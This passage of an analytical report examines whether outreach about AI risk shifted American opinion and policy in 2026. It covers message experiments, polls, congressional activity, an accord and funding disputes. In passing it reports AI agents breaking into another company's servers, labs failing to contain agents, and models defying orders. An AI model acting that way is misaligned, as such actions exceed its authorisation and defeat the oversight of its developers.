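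One result fit the critics' prediction. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

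These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. They are less relevant to the critics' worry about institutions, because a survey respondent can call both problems serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on facial recognition. Testing whether institutions neglect one problem for the other would require records of debates, budgets and newspaper space.

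### What people find compelling

Groups that want to mobilise the public often use a different method, asking people to choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, whose survey of five countries that June had found that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. The messages covered six themes, with three for each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

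Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

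This method forces people to choose, so it is useful for ranking messages, but it cannot show whether any message changed anyone's mind. The top-ranked message may only repeat what people already think, and even the one ranked last may persuade them. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One line about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt what was real lowered the average for the mental health theme.

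Ratings of how compelling a message is may not reflect how much it changes people's beliefs. AI Impacts tested eleven arguments, including a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated the control third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the danger. People may call an argument compelling because it is clear or easy to agree with.

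A compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. This weakens the case for jobs as the best theme for a campaign that needs people to write to their representatives.

### The order of topics in a speech

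A campaign that combines several themes in a longer message has to choose their order. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends one order after focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like.

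Engagious recommends that speakers start with problems people already notice, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The speaker then describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before moving on to future dangers, including people using AI to seize control and AI threatening humanity by itself. The speech ends with specific rules, such as government testing and a switch that can shut AI down in a crisis.

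In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and people found the future dangers much more plausible.

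A real incident could well be more convincing than a prediction from the head of a company that sells AI. But the August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report testing the same topics in a different order, so we can't tell whether the order mattered. Before the first round, the firm had expected that it would need to start with present problems.

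Engagious doesn't name a client, say how many people took part or give any dial scores, so other groups can't judge how large the improvement was or whether the sponsor wanted a particular answer. Dial tests also measure reactions to a sentence as people hear it, in a room where they may influence one another. They are better for finding lines that fail. The line about AI making people dumber failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, and a speaker can use that without knowing the score.

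### Famous names and human-like language

The July result is a problem for campaigns that depend on experts and company heads. ControlAI, for example, opens its briefings with the people who signed the extinction statement. But in the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising estimates of AI risk.

One reader's explanation is that the experts' number may have pulled participants' estimates down towards it. In the argument, experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was, for example, 5%, much lower than the average participant's. If so, campaigners can still cite experts but should be careful about giving the public a number. The extinction statement contains no number, and lawmakers may care more than the public about who signed it.

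Readers of the first Existential Risk Observatory study wondered whether a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings did so well because of his reputation. Another reader noted that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Barrat's skill as a speaker may have mattered more than Hawking's reputation.

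Campaigners also argue over whether to describe AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles about either chatbot models or recommendation systems, and half the readers got versions that described AI in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to most of the readers' views on AI, including whether people might lose control of it. The study tested only one reading session, so repeated exposure over years could still have an effect.

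A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their beliefs about loss of control, which are central to the case for existential risk, had changed.

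Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after, but changed their questions about testing and loss of control. Part of the change in confidence about testing may therefore come from the new questions. Still, the experiment suggests that what an article says about AI matters more than whether its verbs make AI sound human.

### From worry to support for rules

People may support a law on AI without believing the whole argument about extinction. Engagious found in its July focus groups that participants supported six policies, including safety tests and limits on chip exports, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific policies better than the general idea of "more regulation". Campaigners for mandatory testing may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone. Winning support for a ban on superintelligence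 is harder, because voters who worry only about jobs have less reason to want one.

Messages can also change beliefs more than they change support for regulation. In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the risks or the benefits of AI for jobs, health care and education. Compared with people who read neither article, those who read about the risks expected AI's effects to be 0.8 points worse on seven-point scales, but their support for federal regulation was only 0.21 points higher. The article on benefits made people more optimistic but did not reduce their support for regulation.

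Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after poll. But the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and they could not apply the same filter to the control group, which had nothing to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group.

Support for regulation may also have had little room to rise. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, and found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. When people chose between hypothetical proposals, those that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety.

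That pattern is consistent with worry leading to support for stricter rules, but the survey didn't try to change anyone's view of the risk. People who already distrust new technology may both worry more about AI and want stricter rules for it. The experiment with mock articles is better evidence of how messages affect opinion, and the articles had a small effect on support for regulation.

Some people in AI safety have feared that publicity could set off a military race. In its first study, Existential Risk Observatory found no increase in the share of people who supported military involvement in AI development. That is mildly reassuring about public opinion, but governments could start a race without the public asking for one.

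### Whether anyone tested understanding

These experiments mostly measured how worried people were or which policies they liked. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but people can think they understand something they can't explain. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. This doesn't show that teaching people about AI would raise their support, since those who already know more may differ from other people in other ways.

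Hou and colleagues came closest to a real test. Participants answered reading questions after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. Only three of the 100 people who read about catastrophic risks failed, so ordinary readers can answer questions about such articles right after reading them. But the researchers used the questions to check attention, and did not measure what participants knew beforehand or remembered later.

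None of these experiments asked people to explain why an AI system might resist its makers' control, or to give a good reason to doubt that it would. This understanding could matter when people hear a critic's reply, because someone who knows only that AI is frightening has no argument to compare it with.

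## Have public opinion and policy moved because of outreach?

American opinion about AI shifted between 2022 and 2026, and in the autumn of 2026 Congress began to pay the subject close attention. Outreach is one possible cause of both changes, but there are strong alternative explanations. Outside experiments, where researchers choose the message and know who saw it, people hear about AI from campaigners, employers, the news and the chatbots they use, and nobody records which of these changed their minds.

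### More people name AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory has measured unprompted awareness of extinction risk from AI since December 2022. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts people as aware of the risk if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". Because the question doesn't mention AI, people can't simply agree with a suggestion. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share in the summer of 2026 was nearly five times that in the first survey.

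| Survey | Listed AI | Change in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to +10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to +8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | +3 to +15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | +3 to +17 |

The intervals allow for chance differences between samples of 300 people, the size the group reports. For the latest rise, the standard error is:

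√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points on either side of the measured 10.

Chance can't explain the whole rise in awareness from 7% to 34%. The group also says that awareness is growing faster over time, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025. If the true rise since then was close to 3 points, awareness has grown no faster than before.

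The calculation also assumes random samples, but the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they may use AI more than other Americans do. A constant bias would distort the estimated level of awareness more than the trend. But if people on Prolific heard about AI risk sooner than everyone else, the measured trend would also be too steep.

"Aware" is also a slightly misleading label, because someone can know the argument well and still list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the group, called the method rough because some participants contradicted themselves or did not take every question seriously. He concluded that awareness was rising, but that majority support for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

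### Agreement is high, but other issues matter more to voters

In polls, most Americans favour caution on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 76% gave priority to safety and 12% to innovation. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar, a Democratic congressman, cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress and said that about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence.

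People can favour a ban without letting it affect their vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that AI came 11th of 16 issues that registered voters rated before the November elections. 44% called it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. The figure for AI was 54% among people who backed Democratic candidates and 34% among those who backed Republicans. These figures may overstate how much AI affects votes, because respondents could call any number of issues very important.

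Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although AI had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year. In the autumn David Shor, the firm's head of data science, put it at 22nd, about level with crime, and said its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Shor gave the new rank in an online exchange quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. The exchange includes no sample size, survey dates or question wording, so the January figure is more reliable.

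*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose for leading its report with the 69% of Americans who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, while giving less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. ITIF also found that Blue Rose had tested a political advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These are fair complaints about how the firm presents opinion, but they don't bear on AI's place in its ranking of issues. The firm ranked AI 29th, a result it would be unlikely to publish if it wanted to exaggerate public alarm.

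80,000 Hours wants AI risk to become one of the country's top two or three priorities. AI as a whole ranks far below that, and many voters who care about it are concerned about other issues, such as local data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, while 8% liked such leaders. A politician could satisfy many of those voters by blocking a data centre without doing anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

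### What could have caused the rise

Political scientists don't have a settled account of why issues gain importance. According to Good Authority, a site where they explain their research, politicians and the media clearly play a role, but the media also respond to what audiences want. The newspaper experiment by King and colleagues separated the media's influence from audience demand by randomising when articles appeared, but only for a few days at a time. Nobody has run a similar experiment covering the four years of news about AI.

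The dates of the awareness surveys allow a rough check on whether outreach raised awareness. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement in May 2023, a month after the second survey, and newspapers around the world covered it. By April 2024 awareness had risen by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. It rose more between then and December 2025, a period in which 80,000 Hours released its video on *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and the Future of Life Institute issued its statement on superintelligence. But AI systems also improved greatly over those 20 months, and we can't tell from two surveys so far apart which mattered more.

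Everyday use of AI is a plausible cause too. Awareness rose from 7% to 12% in the four months after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people first saw a computer write fluent prose, though the pause letter also appeared in that period, just before the April survey. Using AI could also have the opposite effect, since people whose chatbots keep making silly mistakes may find superintelligence harder to believe in.

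Fear of losing work probably explains part of AI's rise in the issue rankings. Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* (2026) cites a June poll in which 73% of working-class voters worried that AI would lead to job losses, and 62% feared that it would affect them or people close to them. Shor found that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses at least somewhat likely within ten years, while 64% said the same of a threat to humanity's survival. Job fears explain the awareness surveys less well, because those surveys count only people who name AI as a possible cause of extinction.

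The events of 2026 best explain the sudden rise in the autumn. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI, a legal research group, says that within weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Mowshowitz calls the resignation a tipping point. If Shor is right that the rise in a single week matched that of the previous year, a gradual programme of talks and videos is unlikely to have caused it directly.

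The Existential Risk Observatory also suggests that events may have raised awareness in 2026, citing faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with the media attention that followed. The group exists to raise awareness, so it had no obvious reason to understate campaigners' influence, but it did not ask respondents where they had heard about the risk. It completed its survey before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have contributed to the 34%.

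Coxon's resignation is hard to classify as either outreach or an event. His departure made news, but he also published a warning that he presumably wanted people to read. Palisade Research, a safety group, has released interviews in which current and former employees of AI companies give their personal views on extinction. Any estimate of outreach's effect depends partly on whether statements like these count as outreach.

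### Does Congress follow public discussion?

Even if outreach raises public interest, lawmakers may not notice. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether they do. Daniel Schiff, who also co-wrote the email experiment with state legislators, collected 4.9 million Twitter posts by the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keyword lists to identify posts about innovation, ethics (which included safety) and international competition, then compared the weekly totals.

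Members of Congress posted about AI 6.7 times in an average week. When public posts were one standard deviation higher, a typical week-to-week variation, members posted about 1.5 more times, an increase of 22.4%. In the other direction, a one-standard-deviation increase in members' posts went with only 2.4% more public posts. More coverage in the Times went with 13.1% more posts by members.

These figures compare posts within the same week, so they can't establish who moved first. Schiff therefore ran another model, which used the previous two weeks to predict the next. It also suggested that the public led Congress, and public posts explained 9 to 10% of the variation in members' attention to AI.

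Public posts about innovation were associated with 20.2% more congressional posts about innovation. For ethics, the increase was 13.1% and not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence when it raises ethical concerns. That may be too strong, because the study was too small to tell whether the true increase for ethics was zero or as large as the one for innovation.

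Over the three years, the share of Congress's posts about AI that discussed ethics grew from almost none to around half, while the share among public posts rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members probably picked up these concerns from sources other than the public, perhaps from experts, journalists or advocacy groups. That would fit the older strategy of speaking to institutions before the public.

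Schiff warns that his results don't prove cause and effect. His models leave out major events, which could have prompted the public and Congress to post at the same time. People who used #AI before 2020 were also not typical voters, since many probably worked in technology. And a member of Congress can post about AI without supporting any law. The study gives some reason to think that lawmakers notice public discussion, but it doesn't show how much of the attention in 2026 came about that way.

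### Lawmakers in the autumn of 2026

Some lawmakers were worried about AI before the summer. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes an earlier House hearing at which Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, opposed the release of any AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe".

Activity increased sharply in September. On the 3rd, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Coxon resigned within about a week. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Her sources thought that only one safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027, the one that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing with Republicans Ted Cruz and John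 Thune.

On the 15th, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the head of America's largest union federation among the scheduled speakers. The event publicized the bill but can't have inspired it, because the bill's sponsors had announced it twelve days earlier. Coxon's resignation also came after the announcement, so it did not cause the bill, but the July attack may have. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), referred to a "frightening new story" about technology companies nearly every day.

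Outreach could still have affected how lawmakers understood the news. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, someone who already knows the argument about loss of control is more likely to see the break-in as an early sign of a larger danger, and not just as a security lapse by careless engineers.

Casar may be the clearest example. Mowshowitz says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded Casar of the existential risk and so prepared him to react to the attack and the resignation. This account is second-hand, and Mowshowitz shares the book's concern. Casar himself gives a different reason for the bill in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, saying that companies keep admitting that their models have escaped control or defied orders. Both could be true, since he may have learned from the book what to look for and been convinced by the news that it was happening.

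Casar had also taken up the subject because of job losses. In August, before announcing the ban, he introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs for people replaced by AI.

His arguments draw on an earlier piece of outreach. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* quotes him as saying that if Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sign statements comparing AI's dangers to nuclear weapons, the country should have a federal agency like the one for nuclear technology. He was almost certainly thinking of the 2023 extinction statement, which asked for nothing specific. Three years later, he was using it to argue for a regulator. The statement may not have changed his mind, but it gave him something to say to colleagues who trusted the companies.

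Nate Soares, the book's other author, told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Mowshowitz quotes the passage. More recently, Soares planned a meeting with one representative, and about six ended up coming through the room. They asked how much time was left and what they should do. Soares thought it was the first time they had asked such questions.

If he is right, years of outreach had not led these members to ask the most basic questions, but events did within weeks. When they did ask, they went to Soares, whose book and talks had made him well known. Outreach may have determined who explained the crisis to them without making Congress care about it. Soares's account is a favourable one from an interested party, though, and it leaves out whom else the members consulted that week.

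A Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI shows a similar pattern. Its witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*. Tenobrus, an online commentator who watched the hearing, reported that most senators understood terms such as "misalignment" and could explain why AI systems that build their successors might become harder to control. One senator asked whether the law should simply forbid AI systems from building their successors. Tenobrus was delighted by the hearing, and a less sympathetic observer might have been less impressed. A full transcript would be better evidence, especially if researchers compared it with what the same senators had said a year earlier.

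### A state law on frontier AI

By June 2026, Illinois had a law on AI that Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls relatively strong. The law came before the July attack and the September resignation, so neither could have caused it.

Company support is the best-documented part of the Illinois law's history. OpenAI was urging Congress to build national rules on existing state measures, including the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supported. But this doesn't mean that the companies caused the law to pass. They had hoped that Congress would override state rules, and a person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead" of any such move. A company in that position may endorse a law because it has failed to prevent one, particularly if the vote has already happened. Endorsements made before the vote would be evidence of influence.

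Outreach may have mattered earlier, when the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The moratorium would have left Illinois with much less freedom to act. But safety groups were only part of the opposition, and the vote only kept a state law possible. Finding out why Illinois legislators acted would mean asking who drafted the bill, who testified and which amendments the companies won.

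In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same state senator, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode, the youth advocacy group, had officially sponsored both bills.

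Advocates' work was therefore not enough to get the stricter bill past the governor. But without groups like Encode, there might have been no bill for the companies to weaken. I would judge this differently if the two bills had differed only in company support, but the second also required much less.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

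Two weeks earlier, such an agreement had looked unlikely. MeriTalk reports that Amodei called for developers to pace their advances, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. On 14 September, Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX" and said the only guardrails AI needed were those from a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The accord created no new regulation, so it did not require him to give up that position.

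The administration had also tried a voluntary approach before the July attack. Semafor reported that in June Trump signed an order suggesting that companies share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. So the events of the summer can help explain why he returned to the subject in September, but not why he preferred voluntary measures.

The accord was voluntary, so it needed the companies to sign it. Its contents also suited them better than the alternatives before Congress. On 16 September, Casar had already rejected relying on auditors paid by the companies and called for a cabinet-level agency. A week later he and Sanders unveiled their bill, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports. Companies facing a possible ban, or a bipartisan bill from the Senate majority leader, had good reason to offer something milder.

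Outreach probably had at most an indirect effect on the accord. The poll of likely voters in mid-September found that only 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 52% disapproved, which gave him a reason to be seen to act. Campaigners may have contributed to that disapproval and to the pressure in Congress. But they had asked for binding rules, a pause or a ban, and the accord provided none of these. It could even make binding rules less likely if lawmakers treat it as a solution. If outreach helped produce the accord, that would be one of its effects too.

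| Outcome | Outreach | Company support | Events of summer and autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Possible, through the defeat of the moratorium and work on the bill | Clear by June 2026, but possibly a response to the law | None, because the law came first |
| White House accord | Indirect at most, through public and congressional pressure | Essential | Probably important for the timing |

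### What evidence would separate the causes

Documents could settle much of the argument about particular policies. For the accord, an investigator would want to see the first draft and find out who wrote it and when the White House approached the companies. If the draft dates from before September, Coxon's resignation is less likely to have influenced it. Public pressure becomes a more likely influence if an official's notes mention polls or the Sanders bill. For a state law, successive drafts would show whether an advocacy group's wording survived and what the companies removed. Interviews with officials would help, but only if someone other than the campaigners conducted them.

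Researchers could test whether outreach shaped lawmakers' reactions to events by comparing their statements. ControlAI had briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers could match those offices with unbriefed ones by party, committee and earlier interest in AI, then compare what each said in the first two weeks after the attack became public. If briefings mattered, the briefed offices should have responded sooner and talked more about loss of control than about ordinary computer security. The same comparison would work at Westminster. Some bias would remain even after matching, because offices that accept a briefing are more interested in AI to begin with.

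Tracking public opinion requires more frequent surveys. A weekly poll that repeated the same questions would show whether salience jumped after the attack, the resignation or a major video, and how quickly it fell again. The poll should also ask people what they had recently heard about AI, and from whom.

A field experiment could go further by running an advertising campaign like the Future of Life Institute's first in cities chosen at random. Polls in cities with and without the advertisements would then measure the direct effect. After the next serious AI incident, researchers could also check whether concern rose more, or lasted longer, in the cities where the advertisements had already run.

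## Who pays for the outreach, and what harm might it do?

An advertising campaign across several cities needs a donor who can give millions of dollars. AI safety groups and the campaigns against them each depend heavily on a few people who made fortunes in technology. Critics say that this money buys hidden advertising and fake grassroots support, and that the warnings about AI themselves do harm.

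### Donors to AI safety outreach

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has funded both Tarbell's journalists and Horizon's congressional fellows. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article hostile to the movement, says Coefficient Giving has also given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million. The Center does research as well as advocacy, so only part of that money will have paid for outreach.

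Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another of Tarbell's donors. The Future of Life Institute makes grants, including to video creators, and runs its own advertising campaigns.

Anthropic has become a major political donor. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Before the November elections, the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But if that money covers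 salaries and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections instead.

PauseAI has much less money. In 2026 a commenter on the forum post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how the group would tell volunteers that it had funds only until October.

### The industry's campaigns

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In spring 2026, Transformer noted that the network had reported raising more than $75 million but claimed $140 million. Brockman withdrew a further gift of $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

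OpenAI says it has given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or to Build American AI, the nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. That may be true, since Brockman's gifts are his own, but they still show what one of the company's leaders wants from politics.

Leading the Future's election advertisements often discuss subjects that matter more to voters, such as immigration, and don't mention AI. The cryptocurrency industry used this method successfully in 2024. Build American AI argues in favor of AI and urges Americans to help the country's industry "beat China".

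| Money | Amount | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to the Center for AI Safety | More than $12 million | Claim by The Dossier, a critic |
| Future of Life Institute's advertisements | $8 million | Press report |
| Future of Life Institute's support for creators | $100,000 a month | Its stated plan, not a record of payments |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | About $40 million | Scripps News; Anthropic announced a $20 million pledge in February |
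| Donors to Leading the Future | $75 million to $140 million in spring 2026 | The network reported the lower figure and claimed the higher one |
| Meta's spending on state elections | $65 million | The company's announced plans |
| Leading the Future to Build American AI | $500,000 by the end of 2025 | Federal election records |
| Build American AI to influencers | $5,000 per video | Offers that creators and an agency employee described to WIRED, not confirmed payments |

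The Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's count of federal records. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but he said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks then spent much less on close races in the general election. Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported lost, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money.

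### Who tells viewers about the sponsor

Build American AI's influencer campaign had two stages, according to a WIRED investigation summarised by The Insider, a Russian news outlet. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One posted a video to 1.4 million Instagram followers on 1 April. It was labelled as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. When The Insider checked later, the post mentioned a partnership with Build American AI, but many followers would already have watched the video by then.

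In the second stage, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. A suggested script had the creator say they had "just found out" that China was trying hard to overtake the United States, which could put their children's data at risk. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies encouraged influencers to deliver such messages while cooking or looking after children. Some refused. With a label, viewers would have known the video was paid for, but the script would still have presented a sponsor's message as the creator's own discovery.

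A later investigation suggests that undisclosed promotion goes well beyond Build American AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X, in which more than 80 influencers were probably paid. Most of the articles they promoted favoured the industry, and only three were cautious about AI. Most posts had no label, though one named Build American AI as the advertiser.

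Model Republic identified the campaigns from tracking links used by a marketing firm that, according to an archived contract, pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. That is good evidence of a commercial arrangement, but it doesn't prove that any particular post earned money. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, but has released its data for others to check.

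ControlAI has been more open. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer about its paid YouTube collaborations, and Hank Green, whose science channel it sponsored, distinguished the sponsored work from unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. Green also disagreed with ControlAI in public, so the sponsorship evidently did not determine his opinion. But few viewers of the sponsored episode will have read the newspaper, so disclosure has to appear in the video itself.

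Advertising labels fit fellowships less well, because a fellowship may not pay for any particular video. The Frame Fellowship, for example, required creators to devote much of their output to AI, and viewers would still want to know that. Creators could name the funder and state any conditions at the start of a video, and funders could publish a list of everyone they support, with amounts. If both sides did this, viewers could judge ControlAI's videos and Build American AI's by the same standard.

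Disclosing that a nonprofit paid for a message doesn't reveal who funded the nonprofit. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping the original donors anonymous, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is particularly credible because both are on the same side: Transformer's main funder is a leading donor to AI safety.

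Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Safety groups that ask companies to be transparent could publish the names of their own large donors without waiting for the law to require it.

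### Real protesters with undisclosed funders

Critics on both sides also accuse each other of astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up. If the advertisements brought in 500,000 people, each sign-up cost $1.00 to $1.20. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". The people who signed up may sincerely support American AI, but giving an email address takes little commitment.

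The main accusation against the safety side concerns Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and calls itself a "people-powered movement". Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it offered organisers $2,000 a week to help students arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Irreplaceable named no donors. One of its strategists also worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators said Irreplaceable originated at the Center.

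Trade unions and environmental groups also pay organisers, so paying them does not make a protest fake. It matters more whether the participants have their own reasons for coming. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for its protest on 20 October, lists 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United and Public Citizen. Many of them have members and causes of their own.

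Local reports suggest that many protesters cared about issues other than extinction. Students who joined the walkout at Florida A&M University were worried about AI surveillance (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, an environmental engineering student talks about cheating, jobs and the climate, and another organiser demands limits on data centres. A few interviews can't show what most protesters believed, but these people were clearly not repeating a script about superintelligence.

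The astroturfing charge is therefore wrong about the protesters, but it has more force against Irreplaceable's description of itself. The group introduces its organisers as "everyday Americans" and does not mention the Center for AI Safety on its home page. Visitors who learned of the connection might still support the walkout, but they would have a better idea of who was organising it.

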